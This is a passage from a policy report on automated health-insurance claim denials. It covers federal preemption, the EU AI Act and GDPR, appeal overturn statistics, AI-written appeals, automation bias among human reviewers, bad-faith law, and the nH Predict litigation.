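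None of these measures has repealed a state law on insurance claims. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't do so, though the threat of a federal lawsuit still puts pressure on states. Colorado's experience is evidence of that pressure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced its general AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The replacement takes effect in January 2027, but The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

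The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would have little effect on laws about insurance claims. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It preserves state rules for businesses that use those models, and an insurer is normally such a business. One of the bill's two sponsors also wants to let stronger state laws stand. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a broad federal override of state laws less likely.

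Supporters of one national standard are right that separate state rules can be costly, since an insurer in 20 states may need 20 versions of its review process. But federal law has left most insurance regulation to the states for decades, and insurers already file different policies in each, so insurance is a weak example for their case. The NAIC opposes a federal override for this reason, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. States that want to protect their rules from an override could write them without mentioning AI. For example, a law that lets only a physician refuse care on medical grounds applies equally to software, a clerk and a checklist. Such a law would probably be harder to attack, because the White House proposal would let states keep enforcing general consumer protection laws. It would also cover the coded rules that definitions of AI tend to miss.

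### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to requiring developers to write down the objective. Developers of systems the Act classifies as high-risk must prepare technical documentation that includes what the system is designed to optimise for. They must also manage risks, keep logs and design the system so people can oversee it. They must give the documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it, and the Act doesn't prescribe which errors should count for more.

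The Act's high-risk list does not include claims handling by private insurers. Its only insurance entry covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. A public health insurer's claims system could well fall under that entry. A private company that provides compulsory health insurance, as in the Netherlands, is harder to classify.

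The Act has a gap even for public benefits. It counts a system as AI only if the system infers how to produce its outputs, and the EU's lawmakers did not mean to include software that only follows rules written by people. A European copy of MiDAS, the Michigan system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, would probably not count as AI.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A 2025 opinion from the EU's insurance authority asks national supervisors to expect sensible management of AI uses that are not on the high-risk list, including in claims. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious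 effects on people.

### Objections to writing it down

Insurers worry that hospitals will game published rules. Once hospitals know that stairs count, more of their notes will mention stairs. Some of those notes will contain true facts that doctors used to leave out, which improves the decisions, but others will be boilerplate or false. A generous threshold makes gaming easier, since a little false evidence is enough to meet it.

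The danger depends on what the insurer publishes. A doctor who learns that the threshold is 0.25 still doesn't know what probability the software will give her request. The signals a fraud model uses are more sensitive, and an insurer can reasonably show those only to its regulator. The insurer can also audit approved claims. Suppose a false note gains a hospital $500 and auditors check 2% of approvals. Repayment alone won't deter the hospital, because it keeps the money 98% of the time. An additional penalty would have to exceed $24,500, or $4,500 if auditors checked 10%. A plan should therefore budget for the cost of disclosure, whether in audits or in penalties.

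Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Oliva observes that insurers and developers invoke them to keep outsiders from validating their software. A developer may have a legitimate reason to keep secret how its model turns a medical file into a probability. But the aim, the weights and the threshold are the insurer's choices, and a competitor gains little from learning that a plan treats wrongful denials as three times as bad as wrongful approvals. Most of the tests described above need only the system's decisions, not its code. A regulator that does need the code can inspect it in confidence, as California and Texas already allow. An insurer should also make sure that its vendor contract permits this disclosure, testing and inspection, because it can't disclose or test what it has agreed to keep secret.

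The sample objective is less rigid than a list of mandatory denials because it fixes the weights but leaves a physician to judge the patient. Delay is a more realistic problem than the rigidity some critics will fear. If a new treatment appears in February and the panel doesn't meet until the following January, patients could wait almost a year for a sensible rule. The plan could let its medical director make changes in patients' favour at once, with an expiry date, and require full approval for changes that make the system stricter.

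Statutes are harder to revise. California's ban on denials by software will stay in force even if software becomes better than physicians at spotting care that the contract doesn't cover. Lawmakers might still want a person to be responsible for each refusal, but they should have to reconsider the ban on a set date.

The objection about premiums is correct but incomplete. Suppose a plan with 100,000 members receives 2,000 claims a year, each for $1,000, that have a probability of being valid between 0.25 and 0.5. The average is 0.375. Lowering the threshold for payment from 0.5 to 0.25 means paying all of these claims, which costs $2 million, or $20 per member. About 750 of the claims are valid, so the plan already owed $7.50 of that $20. The other $12.50 pays invalid claims so that the 750 valid ones aren't refused. Some members will think that is worth paying and others won't, so an insurer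 could sell both versions of the plan, with the threshold printed next to the premium.

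## How can people challenge a decision and the values behind it?

Even if an insurer prints its threshold next to the premium, a patient may think it was wrong to refuse her claim. She might argue that the insurer misapplied its rule, perhaps because the software missed a page of her surgeon's notes. If she wins, the insurer pays her claim. Or she might accept that the software followed the rule but object to the rule itself, arguing that an insurer shouldn't refuse claims that are probably valid. If she wins that argument, the insurer has to change how it treats everyone with a similar claim.

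Ordinary appeals deal with misapplied rules and rarely change the rules. Suppose an insurer pays only when the probability of coverage is above 90%, and it refuses 1,000 claims that each have a 70% chance of being valid. It has then wrongly denied about 700 valid claims. Ten patients appeal to an independent doctor, who asks whether each claim is more likely than not to be valid, and all ten win. The insurer pays them but keeps its 90% threshold, so about 693 other valid claims remain unpaid.

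### From the denial letter to the courtroom

A patient needs to know why the insurer denied her claim before she can challenge the decision. For American employer plans, federal rules require the denial letter to give specific reasons and cite the plan terms behind them. An insurer that relied on an internal guideline must include it or offer a free copy. It's unclear whether a payment threshold or a language model's instructions count as a guideline, but a patient could reasonably ask for both.

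She then has at least 180 days to appeal to the insurer. The reviewer can't be the person who denied the claim or that person's subordinate, and must review the file from scratch. If the denial was based on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional. These rules are more than 20 years old and don't cover what happens when a new reviewer consults the same software that recommended the denial.

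If the insurer stands by its decision, many privately insured patients can ask for an external review by an independent medical expert, whose decision binds the insurer. The review generally covers medical judgments but not questions such as whether the plan excludes a service. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

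Going to court is a slow, expensive last resort. Members of employer plans can usually recover only the benefit they were owed, and judges often defer to the plan's administrator.

Customers can challenge payment decisions in similar ways. An American bank that rejects a complaint about an unauthorised debit card payment must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. In Britain, a customer who is unhappy with a bank's or insurer's answer can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman considers what is fair and reasonable as well as what the contract says, so it has some room to question a firm's policy, though still only one complaint at a time. The retired customer who sent £20,000 to a fraudster could ask the ombudsman to decide whether she was grossly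 negligent.

### How often patients appeal and win

In 2026, a federal rule made many American insurers publish their prior authorization figures for the first time. In an analysis carried by the Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg News found that five large insurers denied more than 10% of standard requests in 2025 in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans, and that patients won about half of their appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 14 insurers and gives separate figures for each programme.

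| Programme | Standard requests denied in 2025 | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% |

Medicare Advantage may have the highest overturn rate because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial on appeal. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. The safeguard is inexpensive, and the other two programmes could copy it.

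The new figures leave out prescription drugs and the number of appeals, and employer plans don't have to publish any figures. The best source for the number of appeals is older data in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and fully or partly won 80.7% of those appeals. The apparent drop to 67% in 2025 may not be real, because the two analyses count and weight cases differently.

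Patients appeal much less often when a denial comes after treatment. HealthCare.gov insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in every thousand, according to KFF. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. At least 5,881 cases went on to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials.

Surveys of patients show a higher appeal rate than insurers' figures do. In a survey of more than 4,500 privately insured adults, reported in *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026), 21% said that they or a relative had experienced a denial in the past year, and about half of those people had appealed. Both figures can be right because insurers count every rejected bill, including duplicates and claims that a hospital later replaced, while people remember the denials that affected them. But *Are patients giving up on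 prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a survey in which most people who faced a prior authorization delay or denial abandoned the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

A high overturn rate can go with a much lower error rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 denials. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general (HHS OIG) had coding experts and physicians examine a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. HHS OIG estimated from this sample that 13% of the denials were errors, because the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed.

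Patients and their doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the treatment matters and somebody has time for the paperwork. They may also send new evidence, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong given the evidence the insurer had. A revenue executive at a large Illinois medical practice told Bloomberg that about 60% of the practice's successful appeals concerned administrative problems, such as missing records or confusion about what the insurer required.

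The 2019 figures also show that appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected. Of every 100 denials that year, patients appealed about seven or eight and won at least six. If about 13 of the 100 were wrongful, roughly seven or more wrongful denials went uncorrected. This estimate is rough because the sample covered one week and the appeals data covered a whole year.

A newer audit shows that an overturn rate says little about the overall error rate without a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. So of every 100 denials, the insurers reversed about 17 and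 upheld one, and the other 82 weren't appealed. If every appeal was decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 17%, if all 82 unappealed denials were correct, to 99%, if all were wrong. A blind review of a random sample of a few hundred unappealed denials would greatly narrow this range. For example, if physicians found that 20% of them were wrong, the overall error rate would be about a third.

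The audit still gives good reason for concern about the first reviews. NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, processed half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and the insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures don't show that the prediction tool caused the denials, since missing records or badly trained staff could have the same effect.

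Comparing insurers by their overturn rates is just as risky. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% to 86% across the same 19 insurers, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The insurer at 14% may have made careful first decisions or refused to admit its mistakes. The insurer at 86% may have denied requests carelessly, but it may also have been quick to correct itself, and a regulator that punished high overturn rates would give insurers a reason to reject more appeals.

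### Appeals written by AI

Software can now do much of the work that makes patients give up on appeals. The best-known service, Claimable, uses AI to combine a patient's account with clinical studies, insurance law and the plan's own policies. In a press release, Claimable (2026) says that most patients can build an appeal in under 30 minutes and that more than 80% of appeals for established conditions succeed.

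The success rate is less informative than it sounds because Claimable chooses which treatments it handles appeals for, and there is no comparison with similar patients who wrote their own letters. Most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed anyway. Drug manufacturers also buy the company's newest service, and they gain when an insurer pays for their product, even if a cheaper drug would have worked as well.

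But Claimable's service can help some people. Bloomberg described Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer, whose doctors thought a liver transplant was her only chance of a cure. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas refused several times, then approved the transplant after an appeal that Claimable helped write. She received the transplant in May 2026. One case can't establish that the software led to the approval, though few patients could research an appeal like this while having chemotherapy.

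AI-written appeals can also make insurers follow procedures that patients rarely know about. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an 11-page letter that a California psychologist with a damaged spinal cord wrote with Claimable's help. He asked UnitedHealthcare for a decision within 72 hours, the federal limit for urgent cases, as well as review by a named specialist with no link to the original reviewer and the complete claim file. He also sent a copy to the head of the company whose health plan was paying the claims, because an employer can pressure the insurer that runs its plan.

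If appeals became almost free, many more patients would file them, and wrongful denials would save insurers less. The overturn rate would probably fall because people with weaker cases would appeal too, and insurers could misleadingly claim that their decisions had improved. Insurers would also have to handle the extra letters. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* cites patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for technology that could submit requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. The filings don't show that the companies use this technology, but if insurers did automate both sides, a patient could go through every stage of an internal appeal before any person had considered her case.

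AI-written appeals mostly challenge how an insurer applied its rules, but Unell describes a use that goes slightly further. If a state regulator overturns an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, an AI model can reuse the regulator's reasoning in the next patient's appeal. The insurer might drop the demand after enough of these appeals, but nothing forces it to.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

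Many safeguards depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong, but experiments in medicine suggest that people often don't. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

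Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation automation bias. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, explains why claims reviewers may be especially prone to it. The recommendation shifts their own estimate towards it, and agreeing is easier than disagreeing because a reviewer who disagrees has to find reasons, write them down and take responsibility. Reviewers may also have a quota of files to finish. Stanford Health Policy's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools and Health Insurance Coverage Decisions* summarises a similar judgment by Michelle Mello and Sherri Rose, who see Medicare Advantage as a leading example of people not protecting against a machine's errors as they were expected to.

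People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate.

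None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, who may be more or less deferential than radiologists. An insurer could test its own reviewers by adding some files with deliberately wrong recommendations to their normal work and counting how many they catch, while making sure that no planted error reaches a patient. This would be more useful than counting how often reviewers disagree with the software, because a reviewer who never disagrees might be deferring to it, or the software might be right.

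### An automated denial as an injury in itself

In most American states, a policyholder can sue an insurer for bad faith as well as for breach of contract. Contract law alone usually makes an insurer pay only what it already owed, so bad-faith law adds damages to make wrongful denials more expensive. A common test is whether the insurer refused a claim that was not "fairly debatable". Many states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing or recklessly ignored that possibility.

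Courts also consider how the insurer handled the claim, such as whether it investigated properly. But Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that in almost every state, a policyholder who shows that the investigation was bad must also show that the denial was wrong. Washington is one of the few exceptions. Its supreme court held in 1998 that a policyholder could sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the policy didn't cover the loss.

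Schwarcz thinks AI makes this gap more serious. He argues that an insurer injures a customer when it refuses her claim without any person meaningfully considering it, whether or not the refusal is correct. He relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others showing that people care about fair treatment separately from the result, and accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the process seems fair. A customer who uploads her documents to a portal has technically had her say, but nobody has listened to her. She has also paid for a promise of protection, often for years, and is ill or has lost her home when she finds out whether the insurer will keep it.

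He therefore proposes that courts treat a heavily automated denial without meaningful human review as strong evidence of bad faith. Some states might allow a bad-faith claim even if the denial was correct. Others might treat the lack of review as initial evidence of recklessness, which the insurer could try to rebut.

The obvious objection is cost, and the report on Cigna's 1.2-second reviews allows a rough estimate. If doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, the work would have taken 25,000 hours rather than 100. At an illustrative $150 an hour, that is $12.50 per denial, which seems affordable for a $135 nerve test but excessive for a $20 blood test. Insurers could cut the cost by using trained adjusters when the question isn't medical, and by automating approvals, which Schwarcz's proposal does not restrict. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells policies online,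 reported that software alone handled about 55% of its claims approvals by the end of 2025.

The accuracy objection is harder to answer because machines may be better than people at some kinds of claim. Schwarcz accepts that human review in those cases could make decisions procedurally fairer but less accurate. People make mistakes without AI. HHS OIG also sampled 250 payment denials from 2019, found that 18% of the denied claims met the rules, and traced most of those errors to people overlooking documents or to badly programmed systems.

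Whether the loss of accuracy matters depends on how the insurer weighs wrongful denials against wrongful payments. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrongful. Reviewers reverse 30 of those 50, but they also mistakenly reverse 48 of the 950 correct denials, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 68. If a wrongful denial is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, however, the total harm falls from 150 to 108. A plan should therefore keep these reviewers if it adopts the sample objective's weights, but not if it weighs both errors equally. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, reviewers who see only denials can add only wrongful payments, which count for less under the sample objective.

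Schwarcz also concedes that nobody has defined meaningful review. Reviewers can wait out a minimum time, open a file without reading it, or have AI write their notes. He expects courts to begin with the clearest cases, where reviewers had no time, information, authority or reason to disagree, and to work out the rest gradually. That seems realistic, though it would leave insurers unsure of the law for years. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors could give courts better evidence than timing their reviews.

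Schwarcz's case is strongest when an insurer promised a human decision or when the denial may have been wrong. It's weaker when the denial was clearly correct, since the other members of the pool would pay the damages. An apology, an explanation and a proper review might repair most of that injury and cost less than damages. Schwarcz also recognises that attitudes to machines could change, as people already report feeling understood by chatbots. He replies that a chatbot giving advice has no power over the person, unlike an insurer deciding a claim.

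The proposal would not help the more than 150 million Americans with employer health coverage, because federal law blocks state bad-faith claims over those plans. It would also let insurers set the threshold for payment, as California's law on physician review does.

### Changing the rule

The contractors that process traditional Medicare claims write local rules about what they will pay for. A patient who needs a treatment that one of these rules excludes can challenge the rule itself through a separate procedure, as Medicare explains in *What's a "Local Coverage Determination" (LCD)?*. A judge considers whether the rule is reasonable, and the patient doesn't have to show that the contractor misapplied it.

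In HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *In re LCD Complaint*, a patient challenged a contractor's blanket ban on covering a therapy that treats tumours with electric fields. The contractor removed the ban for everyone in its area before the judge decided whether the ban was reasonable. Although the judge therefore dismissed the complaint, the patient's insurer had to reopen her request.

Few people use the procedure. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The Hidden Docket* (2026) counted 12 published decisions in 2024 and six in 2025, and most cases ended before anyone considered the scientific evidence. The procedure also covers only the written rules, so a patient couldn't use it to challenge how sure a reviewer must be that she meets them. Still, private insurers could adopt something similar and let members challenge a threshold or a model's instructions before a panel that can change them.

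Regulators have changed more rules than patients have, because they can examine thousands of decisions at once. HHS OIG found in its 2019 sample that some insurers had refused care based on criteria that weren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A single appeal would not have shown how common this was. The agency that runs Medicare has since restricted the use of such criteria, and HHS OIG marked its recommendation for new guidance as implemented in 2023.

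In 2025 Massachusetts ordered insurers to submit detailed prior authorization data for each type of service. According to KFF, the state then banned prior authorization for a wide range of in-network care, including physiotherapy and scans for cancer patients. Insurers had been approving most requests for some of these services, so the requirement was delaying care for many patients to block a few requests. With the ban, the regulator decided for every insurer it supervises how to weigh delaying necessary care against paying for unnecessary care.

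Published data can also help outsiders put pressure on a single company. In ProPublica's *Delayed Cancer Treatment. Missed Medication*, reporters used the new figures to show that Ambetter, the most popular brand on the federal marketplace, had denied prior authorization requests at a higher rate than any other large insurer there. Four former state insurance commissioners told them that current regulators should investigate. But insurers don't have to break the federal figures down by service or give the number of requests, so outsiders can identify an unusual company but can't tell which of its rules is responsible. In 2026 the government proposed a rule that would require insurers to give the number of requests, but not to break the figures down by service.

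### What lawsuits can uncover

A class action lets many people sue together over a practice that affected all of them. Ordinary bad-faith claims are rarely suited to class actions, because each one depends on the facts of a particular loss. Schwarcz notes that claims about the process would fit much better. Every patient whose file went through the same software would have the same questions about what it did, what the reviewers did and what the insurer knew about the software's error rate. That would make it easier to challenge a system as a whole, but it could also expose insurers to very large judgments and raise premiums.

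The Minnesota lawsuit over nH Predict shows how much a court may reveal about a system's objective. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the question of whether the tool, rather than physicians, had decided the named patients' claims. The court refused, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, and the families then asked for a wide range of documents. On March 9, 2026, the federal court in Minnesota granted much of their request in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*. UnitedHealth must hand over its policies on care after a hospital stay, staff training material, and documents that discuss nH Predict, some of them from as far back as 2017.

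The court denied some of the families' requests for information. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that it refused to order disclosure of the tool's source code, underlying data and built-in medical guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the court also refused requests about the tool's financial benefits and employees' incentives to use it. These refusals could make it harder to prove what the system was rewarded for, including the reported target that kept staff within 1% of the predicted stay.

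Documents about profit have less bearing on this case because the surviving claims concern only UnitedHealth's promises about who would decide. If an insurer's policy stated its threshold and its rules on pay, evidence about both would be directly relevant in the same kind of lawsuit. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers who represent policyholders recommend asking for a system's training data, because showing that the software was designed to optimise payouts could support a bad-faith claim. That argument may work better in a bad-faith case than it did for the families in a contract case.

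Lawsuits of this kind are slow. More than two years after the families sued, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Rights to a person and an explanation in Europe

People in the European Union can challenge some automated denials without first showing that the denial was wrong. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. The rules are stricter for health data, so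 a health insurer would usually need the person's explicit consent or authorisation under a specific law.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made by automated means alone, so an insurer might try to avoid it by having someone sign each denial. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose staff nearly always follow a vendor's score might not escape Article 22 by adding a signature. This is a better test than the American bans on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, because it depends on how much the software influences the decision.

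The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025, the court applied this rule to the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company that did the check must explain, in terms she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her interest in seeing it against the company's interest in keeping it secret. A similar rule might have helped the Minnesota families.

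Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main reasons for it. The right covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, so a patient refused by a public health insurer could probably use it, but a customer whose private insurer rejects a claim could not. The right will probably have little practical effect until the Act's postponed high-risk rules apply.

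For the rehabilitation patient, a good explanation under either law would include whether the stairs would have changed the result. If the insurer's software gave them no weight, she could argue that it had ignored something the policy covers. But if the insurer considered the stairs and refused because it was only 80% sure that she needed another week, neither article gives her a right to a lower threshold. EU law does let approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups of people, including over breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation with explanations from hundreds of patients could work out the threshold and raise it with the regulator, even if no patient could have noticed it alone.
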